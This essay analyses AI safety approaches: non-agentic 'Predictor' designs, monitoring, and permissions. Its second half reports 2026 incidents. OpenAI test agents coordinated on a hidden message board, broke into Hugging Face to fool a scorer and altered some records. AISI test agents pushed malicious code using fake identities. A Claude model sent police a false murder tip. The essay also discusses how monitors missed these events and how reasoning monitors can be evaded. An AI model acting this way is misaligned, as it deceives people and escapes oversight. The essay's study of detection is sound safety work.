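An example from experimental design illustrates the second claim. An engineer knows that a seal fails somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to the nearest degree. If she fixes all her tests in advance, she needs about 1,000. If she tests at 500 degrees first and then halves the remaining range each time, she needs 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which can learn to choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on and even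 how to design a network. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that appeared in no human game.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This is right, given enough training data, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

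The argument also counts many things as agency that Bengio and colleagues would not. For example, a network that learns which words in a sentence matter most has no preference about the world. Their design also allows a trained component to choose tools for improving the Predictor's estimates. An engineer could ask the Predictor which temperature would be most informative to test, run the test herself and add the result to the data for the next training run. That would be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, but it would keep most of the reduction from 1,000 tests to 10. Scientist AI does give up learning from rewards for the effects of its outputs on the world.

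### Mathematics from a single prompt and from teams of agents

Mathematics is a good place to look for what would be lost without agents, since a proof is useful even if the system that found it can do nothing else. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. That was roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems the company had given it, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics.

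Google DeepMind, by contrast, had a team of AI agents do the work for two number theory papers, which it posted on 2 December. The agents used an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). One paper proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. A computer checked the main theorems.

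OpenAI's results are only weak evidence that mathematics would lose little without agents. The two companies used different models on different problems, so the results can't show what the teams of agents added. DeepMind's project also had more human direction than OpenAI's. And a single prompt limits only what people do. After reading it, a model may spend a long time trying approaches, dropping the bad ones and testing the rest, which is similar to what an agent does.

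The models behind both sets of results had also been trained with reinforcement learning, as is standard in the industry. OpenAI's manuscripts therefore show that a model can do research mathematics without a person steering it or a team of agents working with it, but not that a system like Scientist AI could, because its training excludes the usual kind of reinforcement learning.

Developers might be able to make up some of the difference by rewarding the Explainer, the part of Scientist AI that proposes explanations and proof sketches, for finding valid proofs. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on anything that happens in the world, so they could perhaps do this without rewarding the Explainer for influencing anyone. Nobody has published a test of this.

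Mathematics may also be where hidden goals matter least. If a computer can check every line of a proof, the goals of the system that wrote it make little difference. The case for a system without goals is stronger for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a drug is safe for children, and success at proving theorems is weak evidence about those questions.

### Software and AI research

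In software, customers often pay for the action itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, lists recent examples. In one, AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, confirmed they were real and drafted fixes.

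A system that only answered questions could translate the code for Bun file by file. Somebody would then have to run each version, copy the error messages back and ask for a correction. If the job took 5,000 such rounds at two minutes each, it would take a person more than four working weeks. An ordinary script could do this instead, but a script that keeps running the code and requesting corrections until it works is a scaffold, which turns the system into an agent.

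Companies were already selling agents widely in mid-2026, when even the best one fell short of paid professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's test. This fits Gwern's first claim, that buyers will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than the alternative.

The best evidence for the second claim comes from AI companies' use of agents in their own research. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, says these agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August AI systems completed 26% of its internal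 AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

This seems to be speeding up progress. METR estimated in November that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a wide uncertainty range for the speedup, about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it.

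Gwern predicted something like this in 2016, when he wrote that agents would choose training data and design networks better than people do. A company that refused to use agents would now probably improve its models more slowly than its rivals. But using agents to build a system doesn't make that system an agent. LawZero could have coding agents write the software that trains its Predictor, though it would then need to make sure the agents hadn't tampered with it.

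### What developers stand to gain

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says developers build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job will fall at least fourfold each year, even if companies stop increasing their spending on computers. Tasks that still need people would then become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

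Some invented prices show how strong this could become. Suppose a job needs $100 of computing and $50 of a person's time to check the result, so checking is a third of the cost. If the price of computing falls fourfold a year, after three years the computing will cost $1.56, and checking, still at $50, will make up 97% of the total. A manager could then save much only by cutting the checking. Genewein and colleagues add that better models may need much more computing, which would slow the change.

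LawZero has little money to set against this, even with its founding donations of some tens of millions of dollars and the C$300 million that Canada and Germany may contribute. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Even counting Canadian dollars as US dollars, all of LawZero's funding would come to less than two days of that revenue. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, since revenue is not a research budget and the company made an operating loss that quarter. The revenue figure also doesn't separate what customers paid for agents from what they paid for answers. But the gap is so large that LawZero probably couldn't train a Predictor on the scale of the leading models unless a government or a large developer paid for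 it.

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would halt or delay development if it outran their safeguards, according to a press release of 3 September from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The release says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these statements. OpenAI did stop training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But an 11-day pause after an incident is very different from giving up a profitable kind of product, which no leading developer has offered to do.

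### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

If one company loses customers by holding back, a law that holds back all of them might work better. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would:

- permanently ban superintelligent AI
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
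- require developers to submit plans beforehand and get federal approval before releasing an advanced system
- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The sponsors were clearly thinking about autonomy. Their announcement referred to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

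However, the definitions are mostly about capability. Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti reports that when they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human cognitive ability. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity counts under either version.

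The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two of them, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes another three. None of these five is autonomy as such, but neither article names the sixth. The table compares the five traits, on a plain reading of each, with today's agents and with a Predictor that worked as intended.

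| Precursor trait | Agents in 2026 | A working Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Yes, at least in part | Perhaps, if researchers used its answers to choose experiments |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, as at Hugging Face | Not by itself, though its answers might help a hacker |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends on the model and its safeguards | Its knowledge might, and only the scaffold would withhold it |
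| Deceiving people | Yes, in tests and in some real incidents | No |
| Modifying its own functions | Possibly, if it can reach its own code | Not without a scaffold |

A Predictor does better than an agent on several rows, but it could still fall under the ban because of its knowledge. A very good one might count as superintelligent, since a system only has to exceed human cognitive ability to qualify. The bill therefore gives developers little reason to switch to non-agentic designs. Anthony Aguirre's proposal to restrict systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would give them a clearer reason, because they could stay within the limit by leaving out the autonomy.

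Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, and having any one of those traits would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

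The objection is correct about the wording, at least if the sponsors describe current models accurately. The sponsors may not consider the wording a mistake, since they want to pause advanced AI and think some existing models are already out of control. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But a ban on any system able to deceive people could cover an ordinary chatbot if read broadly, and a ban on possession could apply to a university that had downloaded one. If Congress means to stop only the most advanced systems, the bill needs narrower definitions.

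Others object to what the country would give up. On the day of the first announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families, and that banning such advances would be "a profound mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking it seriously but asked for a more measured approach. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team. According to Roll Call, some critics, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because foreign developers could carry on. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements but would not delay the pause until they were reached.

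Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which makes strong AI legislation much more likely according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), although President Trump would still have to sign it. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar now also favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Such a bill would affect the work in which agents have recently become most valuable to their developers, but companies could still sell agents for shopping or accounting.

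### Good enough for science

Supporters of non-agentic AI can reply that it only needs to be good enough for the jobs where its advantages matter most, which are answering scientific questions and acting as a guardrail on agents that other companies run. They don't have to show that it could replace agents everywhere.

In much of science, Amdahl's law favours non-agentic AI. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to get from an idea to patients, mostly because of laboratory work and clinical trials, and researchers spend two weeks deciding which of an AI system's suggestions to follow. Handing those decisions to an agent would save about 0.4% of the total time. A Predictor that picked better candidates could save years by avoiding failed trials, without acting itself. In software, by contrast, a test may take seconds, so waiting for a person to approve each step causes most of the delay.

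The advantage would shrink if agents could speed up the experiments, for example by running automated laboratories day and night. It would disappear if reinforcement learning made models much better at science, because a Predictor would then suggest worse candidates than an agent, and the extra failed trials would outweigh the reduction in risk. A fair test would give a Predictor and an agent the same past data on drug candidates and compare their forecasts of trials that finished later. If the Predictor did about as well, medicine could have much of what ITIF fears losing, without giving AI systems the power to act.

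The reply does less to answer whether developers would hold back. A good scientific Predictor wouldn't stop anyone from buying coding agents, and it might help the companies that build them. Guarding agents fits the existing incentives better, because a company that sells agents has a reason to pay for a guard if its customers or insurers demand one. LawZero's plan to start with a guardrail for other companies' systems therefore makes commercial sense, but it depends on those companies continuing to run agents.

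## Do overseers detect agent misbehaviour in time?

Monitoring and rules limit harm only if someone notices an agent misbehaving in time to intervene. In three incidents in July 2026, two at leading developers and one at a government institute, the organisations had records of what their agents were doing but took between three days and ten weeks to recognise the misbehaviour.

| Incident | What the overseers had on record | Who noticed | Delay |
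|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to each other | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | 9 days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents |
| Agents in a British government test target real people and organisations, 25–28 July | Transcripts and network traffic | The institute's security team | About 3 days after the first such action |
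| One of Anthropic's models sends police a false murder tip, 18 July | Test logs | Anthropic | 72 days |

All three happened during tests, two of them with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The delays therefore don't show how quickly these organisations would notice a misbehaving agent that a customer was using.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and apart from each other. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes warnings on three occasions before the intrusion:

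- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents in it were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** another alert followed an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took it offline and closed the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

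Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, but agents had started a new one by 8 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board and did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Other people in the company had known about it for weeks. The security tools had worked on both dates, but the people in charge saw a fault in one service and repaired it. Because they did not know about the messages, they had little reason to ask whether the next batch of agents would also cooperate.

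About 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

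On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which led the company to discover that its agents had earlier broken into Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies shared what they knew. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI. But as far as OpenAI's account shows, the intrusion into Hugging Face never set off an alert at OpenAI.

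Agent identifiers would probably not have helped, because deployers attach them to traffic they expect, and OpenAI did not expect these agents to contact an outside company.

The speed of the attack left people little time to react. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about five a minute, or almost 300 in the time a reviewer might take if they needed an hour to decide what was happening.

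Stopping the agents took time too. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### The British test and the false police tip

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was also testing models' ability to attack computer systems. It gave its agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In its *Incident Report*, the institute says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code.

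On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Unlike OpenAI's staff on 27 June, AISI's staff stopped the test first and investigated afterwards.

However, the first unsanctioned action had taken place on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. The alert depended on one agent sending data in an unusual way. AISI found the other actions only by searching all 122 transcripts with automated tools and expert readers. The malicious code did no harm because a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has since started building monitors that can block an action during a test, and it is checking its past tests for similar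 behaviour it may have missed.

Anthropic's case was slower, although much simpler. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model used the form to claim it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to the company's October report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

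An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The police hadn't noticed the tip because the notification had gone to spam. They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

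The message was short and plainly worded, yet it sat unread in a log for ten weeks. By luck, the spam filter limited the damage. Without it, a detective might have spent days on the tip. The October report also describes Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and working around restrictions to get data available only for a fee. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

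A monitor can also work well and still miss a case like this one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an Anthropic classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably have let the form through, because the model that sent the tip had internet access by design and hadn't escaped from anything.

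### What the logs revealed afterwards

Logs were far more useful for explaining the Hugging Face incident than for stopping it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow an idea from one agent to the next.

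The transcripts showed that the agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said that they wanted to steal the answers to their test, but the transcripts showed that they could already produce those answers. An ordinary security log would have recorded the same intrusion whichever motive they had. The written reasoning also showed that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

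OpenAI also checked earlier logs from one of the training runs that produced the main model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. The logs therefore contained a warning sign during training. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. A developer could respond by removing impossible tasks or watching agents more closely when they are stuck.

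However, most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Agents had also altered some of the records, although the investigators found only small changes. To check the coverage, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A company could run a check like this continuously to spot missing records promptly.

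No team could have read so much material in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

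### The limits OpenAI set on investigators

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover and set its period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the discovery in July. It could remove any non-public information from the published findings. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a large financial interest in the outcome chose the investigators and decided what they saw, and that it will be able to do the same after the next incident. Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering to share data.

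To its credit, OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question nine researchers at length, and invited them back twice when the first data set proved too limited. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

The agreement's scope limited what anyone could learn more than the redactions did, because it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. As a result, only OpenAI has described who saw which warning and why nobody stopped the tests, although independent researchers have checked much of the account of what the agents did. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be fairly credible, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, which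 may be the most important decision in the incident.

METR had already said that a proper investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR's staff had six days, and they got most of the transcripts and the interviews but not the main model or the training data.

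In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Unlike the August investigation, this outside review covers monitoring. It is a step towards a standing arrangement, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it.

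### What people outside can see

Members of the public have no access to transcripts. They depend on what developers publish, what users report and what victims notice.

For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 agents. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no published information about third-party testing for 23. Some developers may have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell them apart from developers that never ran a test. A hospital choosing between two such agents would have to ask for the results as a condition of buying.

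The Index is also limited to products, but about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Index would not have included that model, no matter how much developers improved the safety information they publish.

The Loss of Control Observatory tries to count misbehaviour in ordinary use by collecting reports that users post on X. A well-documented post can show that a kind of problem exists outside the laboratory, but the number of posts is a poor measure of how often it happens. An incident is counted only if the user notices it, uses X, decides to write about it and gives enough detail for somebody to recognise it as misbehaviour. A funny or alarming incident is more likely to be counted than a few invented figures in a spreadsheet. Employers may also forbid staff to post about company systems.

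The totals could be misleading. Suppose one agent misbehaves 1,000 times in a month and users post about 2% of the cases, while a more fashionable agent misbehaves 200 times and users post about 20%. The Observatory would count 20 cases for the first and 40 for the second, although the first misbehaved five times as often. Trends have the same problem. If the number of users doubles and newspaper stories make each user twice as likely to post, the count will quadruple even if agents behave as before.

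The bias is worst for detection, because an incident that nobody notices produces no post. Successful concealment would therefore make the figures look better. None of the July incidents began with an ordinary user who could have complained about an agent on X.

METR can see more of what goes on inside companies because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents escaped test environments or tried to hide what they had done. The report doesn't give a rate either, and it counts only incidents that somebody noticed.

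Victims sometimes detect misbehaviour better than monitors do. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and the maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code. But a victim sees only the damage and may not know its cause. Hugging Face had called in the FBI before it learned that the intrusion came from another company's test.

### Were these failures of attention and design?

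Defenders of monitoring can reply that these incidents show how badly organisations had set it up, and are weak evidence of how well it can work. OpenAI had been reading the reasoning of its internal coding agents for some time, but had watched agents in research and testing much less closely. AISI had no monitor designed for its test. Anthropic had the false tip in its logs all along. In each case the evidence was available, and the failure was in who looked, what they looked for and what they were allowed to do about it.

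The number of agents strengthens this reply. Suppose a monitor that read the agents' reasoning had only a 1% chance of recognising the attack in any one transcript. If those chances were independent, the probability of missing all 700 agents would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. In practice they wouldn't be independent, since a monitor that misunderstands one agent is likely to misunderstand the next. But many of these agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, so even a mediocre monitor would have had a good chance of catching at least one.

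OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In early experiments, its automatic reviewer for customers' coding agents would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These results are useful, but OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the monitor in the first claim benefited from that, the July incident is no longer a fair test of how well it would detect the next one, which may look different.

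In August OpenAI also set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to stop the test, because the alert was not false. But agents working at the pace of the July attack could take nearly 300 actions in the hour that the two steps allow.

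OpenAI upgraded its security after July, but a research model still escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades were insufficient. OpenAI had recognised the escape and paused training by 26 September, so detection was faster than in July, taking at most six days instead of nine. However, its kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

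The November changes deal with that weakness. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which the company announced on 9 November.

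At the pace of the July attack, an agent group could take about three actions in 35 seconds. That is a good result, but the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order to stop. If OpenAI had had this system in July and noticed nothing until the 20th, it would still have stopped the agents just over nine days after the intrusion began. The automatic stop matters more because it doesn't wait for a person, but it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor can recognise.

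Cotra told Axios that relying on stronger test environments alone is a "losing battle", because the next generation of agents will be better at finding the holes if training gives them the same motivation to cheat. Monitoring written reasoning can also fail, because training can teach a model to leave out its intentions, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 experiments. The July agents wrote freely about their plans, but developers can't count on the next ones to do so.

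The reply explains the July delays well. Modest attention would have caught all three incidents sooner, and OpenAI's staff had enough information on 27 June to stop the tests. The reply is less convincing as a forecast, because it assumes that monitors will improve at least as fast as the agents they watch. These incidents can't be used to test that assumption, because they include only misbehaviour that somebody eventually noticed.

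### The figures that would settle it

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many violations occurred and how many were caught. Incident reports can't provide the total, but outside testers could plant a known number of violations in a developer's ordinary work without telling the people who monitor it. If they planted 300 and the monitors caught 270, the detection rate would be 90%. If the monitors caught all 300, the true miss rate would probably be below 1%, because a monitor that missed 1% of violations would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰).

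Developers should publish separate detection rates for open and concealed violations. A monitor that catches nearly every open violation but hardly any concealed ones could still have a high average, and agents can learn from such a monitor to conceal their violations. Developers should also publish the false alarm rate, since staff who deal with hundreds of false alarms a day will find it harder to take the next alarm seriously.

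Delays need to be broken into stages, because each has a different remedy:

| Stage | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic's false tip | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the harmful act to the alert or discovery | 8 days | 72 days | Monitors that run during the work |
| From there to knowing the cause | 1 day | Little or none, since the log showed it | Better records and people who share what they know |
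| From knowing the cause to public disclosure | 1 day | 11 days | A legal deadline |

The most useful figure would be the share of violations that overseers stopped before they took effect, with the slowest cases listed separately. A single average delay would not be enough. If a company caught 95 violations within a minute and the other five after ten weeks, the median delay would be one minute, but those five could do most of the damage.

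Testers can plant only the violations they can imagine. Comparing two independent searches of the same real logs would help to estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose an automated monitor finds 60 violations and human auditors find 50, with 40 found by both. The auditors found two-thirds of the monitor's cases, so their 50 are perhaps two-thirds of the total, which would be about 75. Together the two searches found 70, so about five remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same violations, so the auditors shouldn't use the monitor's model to read the logs.

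OpenAI's 35-second halt and its 30-minute goals cover only what happens after a monitor has raised the alarm. The four groups now working inside the company are well placed to measure what happens before then, if OpenAI lets them publish the results.

Suppose tests showed that monitors stopped 99% of planted violations, including concealed ones, before they took effect, and that this rate held across several generations of models. The worry that agents will misbehave unseen would then be a much weaker reason not to build them. If the rate fell with each new model, faster alerts and better staffing would only delay the problem, and the case for non-agentic AI would be considerably stronger.

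## The three approaches applied to one task, and how they combine

The harm from a missed fault depends on the job the AI system was doing and on who else could have caught the fault. Suppose a hospital discovers that any patient logged in to its booking software can read somebody else's appointments by changing a number in the web address. A patch fixes this by checking that each booking belongs to the logged-in account. As cleanup, the patch also deletes bookings that belong to no account.

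These 6,000 bookings look like leftovers from testing, but receptionists entered them for patients who phoned. The hospital's test copy of the database contains no phone bookings, so the patch passes every test. On the real system it deletes 50 bookings a second and finishes in two minutes. The hospital last backed up its data at 2 a.m.

### Who could stop the loss

If the hospital uses a non-agentic system, an engineer called Nadia gets the patch from the software's supplier and asks a Predictor about it. The Predictor estimates a 97% chance that the patch will close the flaw and a 2% chance that it will take the booking page offline for an hour. Both estimates may be accurate, but neither concerns deleted bookings. If she asked whether any patient could lose an appointment, its answer might include the fact that some patients book by phone, and she could check with the receptionists.

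Nadia is the only person who can prevent the loss, and she can take as long as she likes before installing the patch. But if attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw each day, a five-day review gives them an almost 10% chance of finding it before she finishes. When the bookings disappear, the hospital is accountable to its patients. It would have little reason to blame the Predictor's developer, since the system answered Nadia's questions correctly.

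A monitored agent writes the patch, tests it and installs it at 11 p.m. the same day. A clean-up during the repair deletes bookings, but the monitor checks for stolen data and disabled security tools, and the clean-up looks like ordinary maintenance. Nobody notices the missing bookings until the receptionists arrive in the morning. If the hospital had added a rule to halt any program that deletes more than 500 bookings, the monitor could have stopped the clean-up after about ten seconds.

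The activity log shows which step deleted the bookings. The hospital can restore most of them from the backup, but not those that receptionists entered in the 21 hours between the backup and the patch. A log that included the contents of each deleted booking would let the hospital restore those too, but it would also contain patients' details. Monitoring doesn't determine who pays. The patients will complain to the hospital, and its contract with the agent's developer may or may not let it recover the cost.

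Under the third approach, the hospital gives the agent permission to change the program but not to delete bookings. The clean-up step then fails with an error message, and no patient loses a booking. Nobody could stop the fault earlier or more dependably. However, some repairs require deleting data, so the hospital might have granted that permission too.

The last safeguard would then be Tomas, the head of IT, whom the hospital has named as responsible for the agent. He is accountable to the hospital, which is accountable to the patients. Tomas sees a request to "close booking flaw and remove unused entries" and approves it in nine seconds. A preview showing that the patch would delete 6,000 bookings would probably have stopped him.

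Suppose one of those patients misses a cancer check and sues. The agent's developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen such an odd chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, contends that accepting such arguments puts responsibility in the wrong place. The argument would be weak here anyway, because accidental deletion is a well-known danger of database repairs, even if the exact cause was unusual.

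Now suppose the user is a contractor who wants to exploit the flaw and sell patients' records. A Predictor could tell him whether his method would work. Its guardrail might withhold the answer, but his question could be hard to distinguish from one Nadia might ask to test the patch. He would still have to carry out the theft himself, whereas a monitored agent might do it for him, although the log would lead investigators to his account. Requiring a second person's approval would help, as would permissions that stop the agent from reading any records he couldn't read himself.

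He could avoid all these controls by running an open-weight model at home. The hospital's best protection would then be to fix the flaw quickly, which is a reason to let an agent do the repair.

| | Non-agentic advice | Monitoring and logs | Permissions, approval and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The system's goals and its power to act | What overseers know about the agent | What the agent may do, and what people owe each other |
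| When | In design and training, and before a person acts | While the agent runs, and afterwards | Before the agent acts, and when someone claims for a loss |
| What it depends on | Training that produces no hidden goals, and a person who asks the right questions | A monitor that recognises the fault, and a way to halt the agent in time | Limits that software enforces, and approvers who read what they approve |
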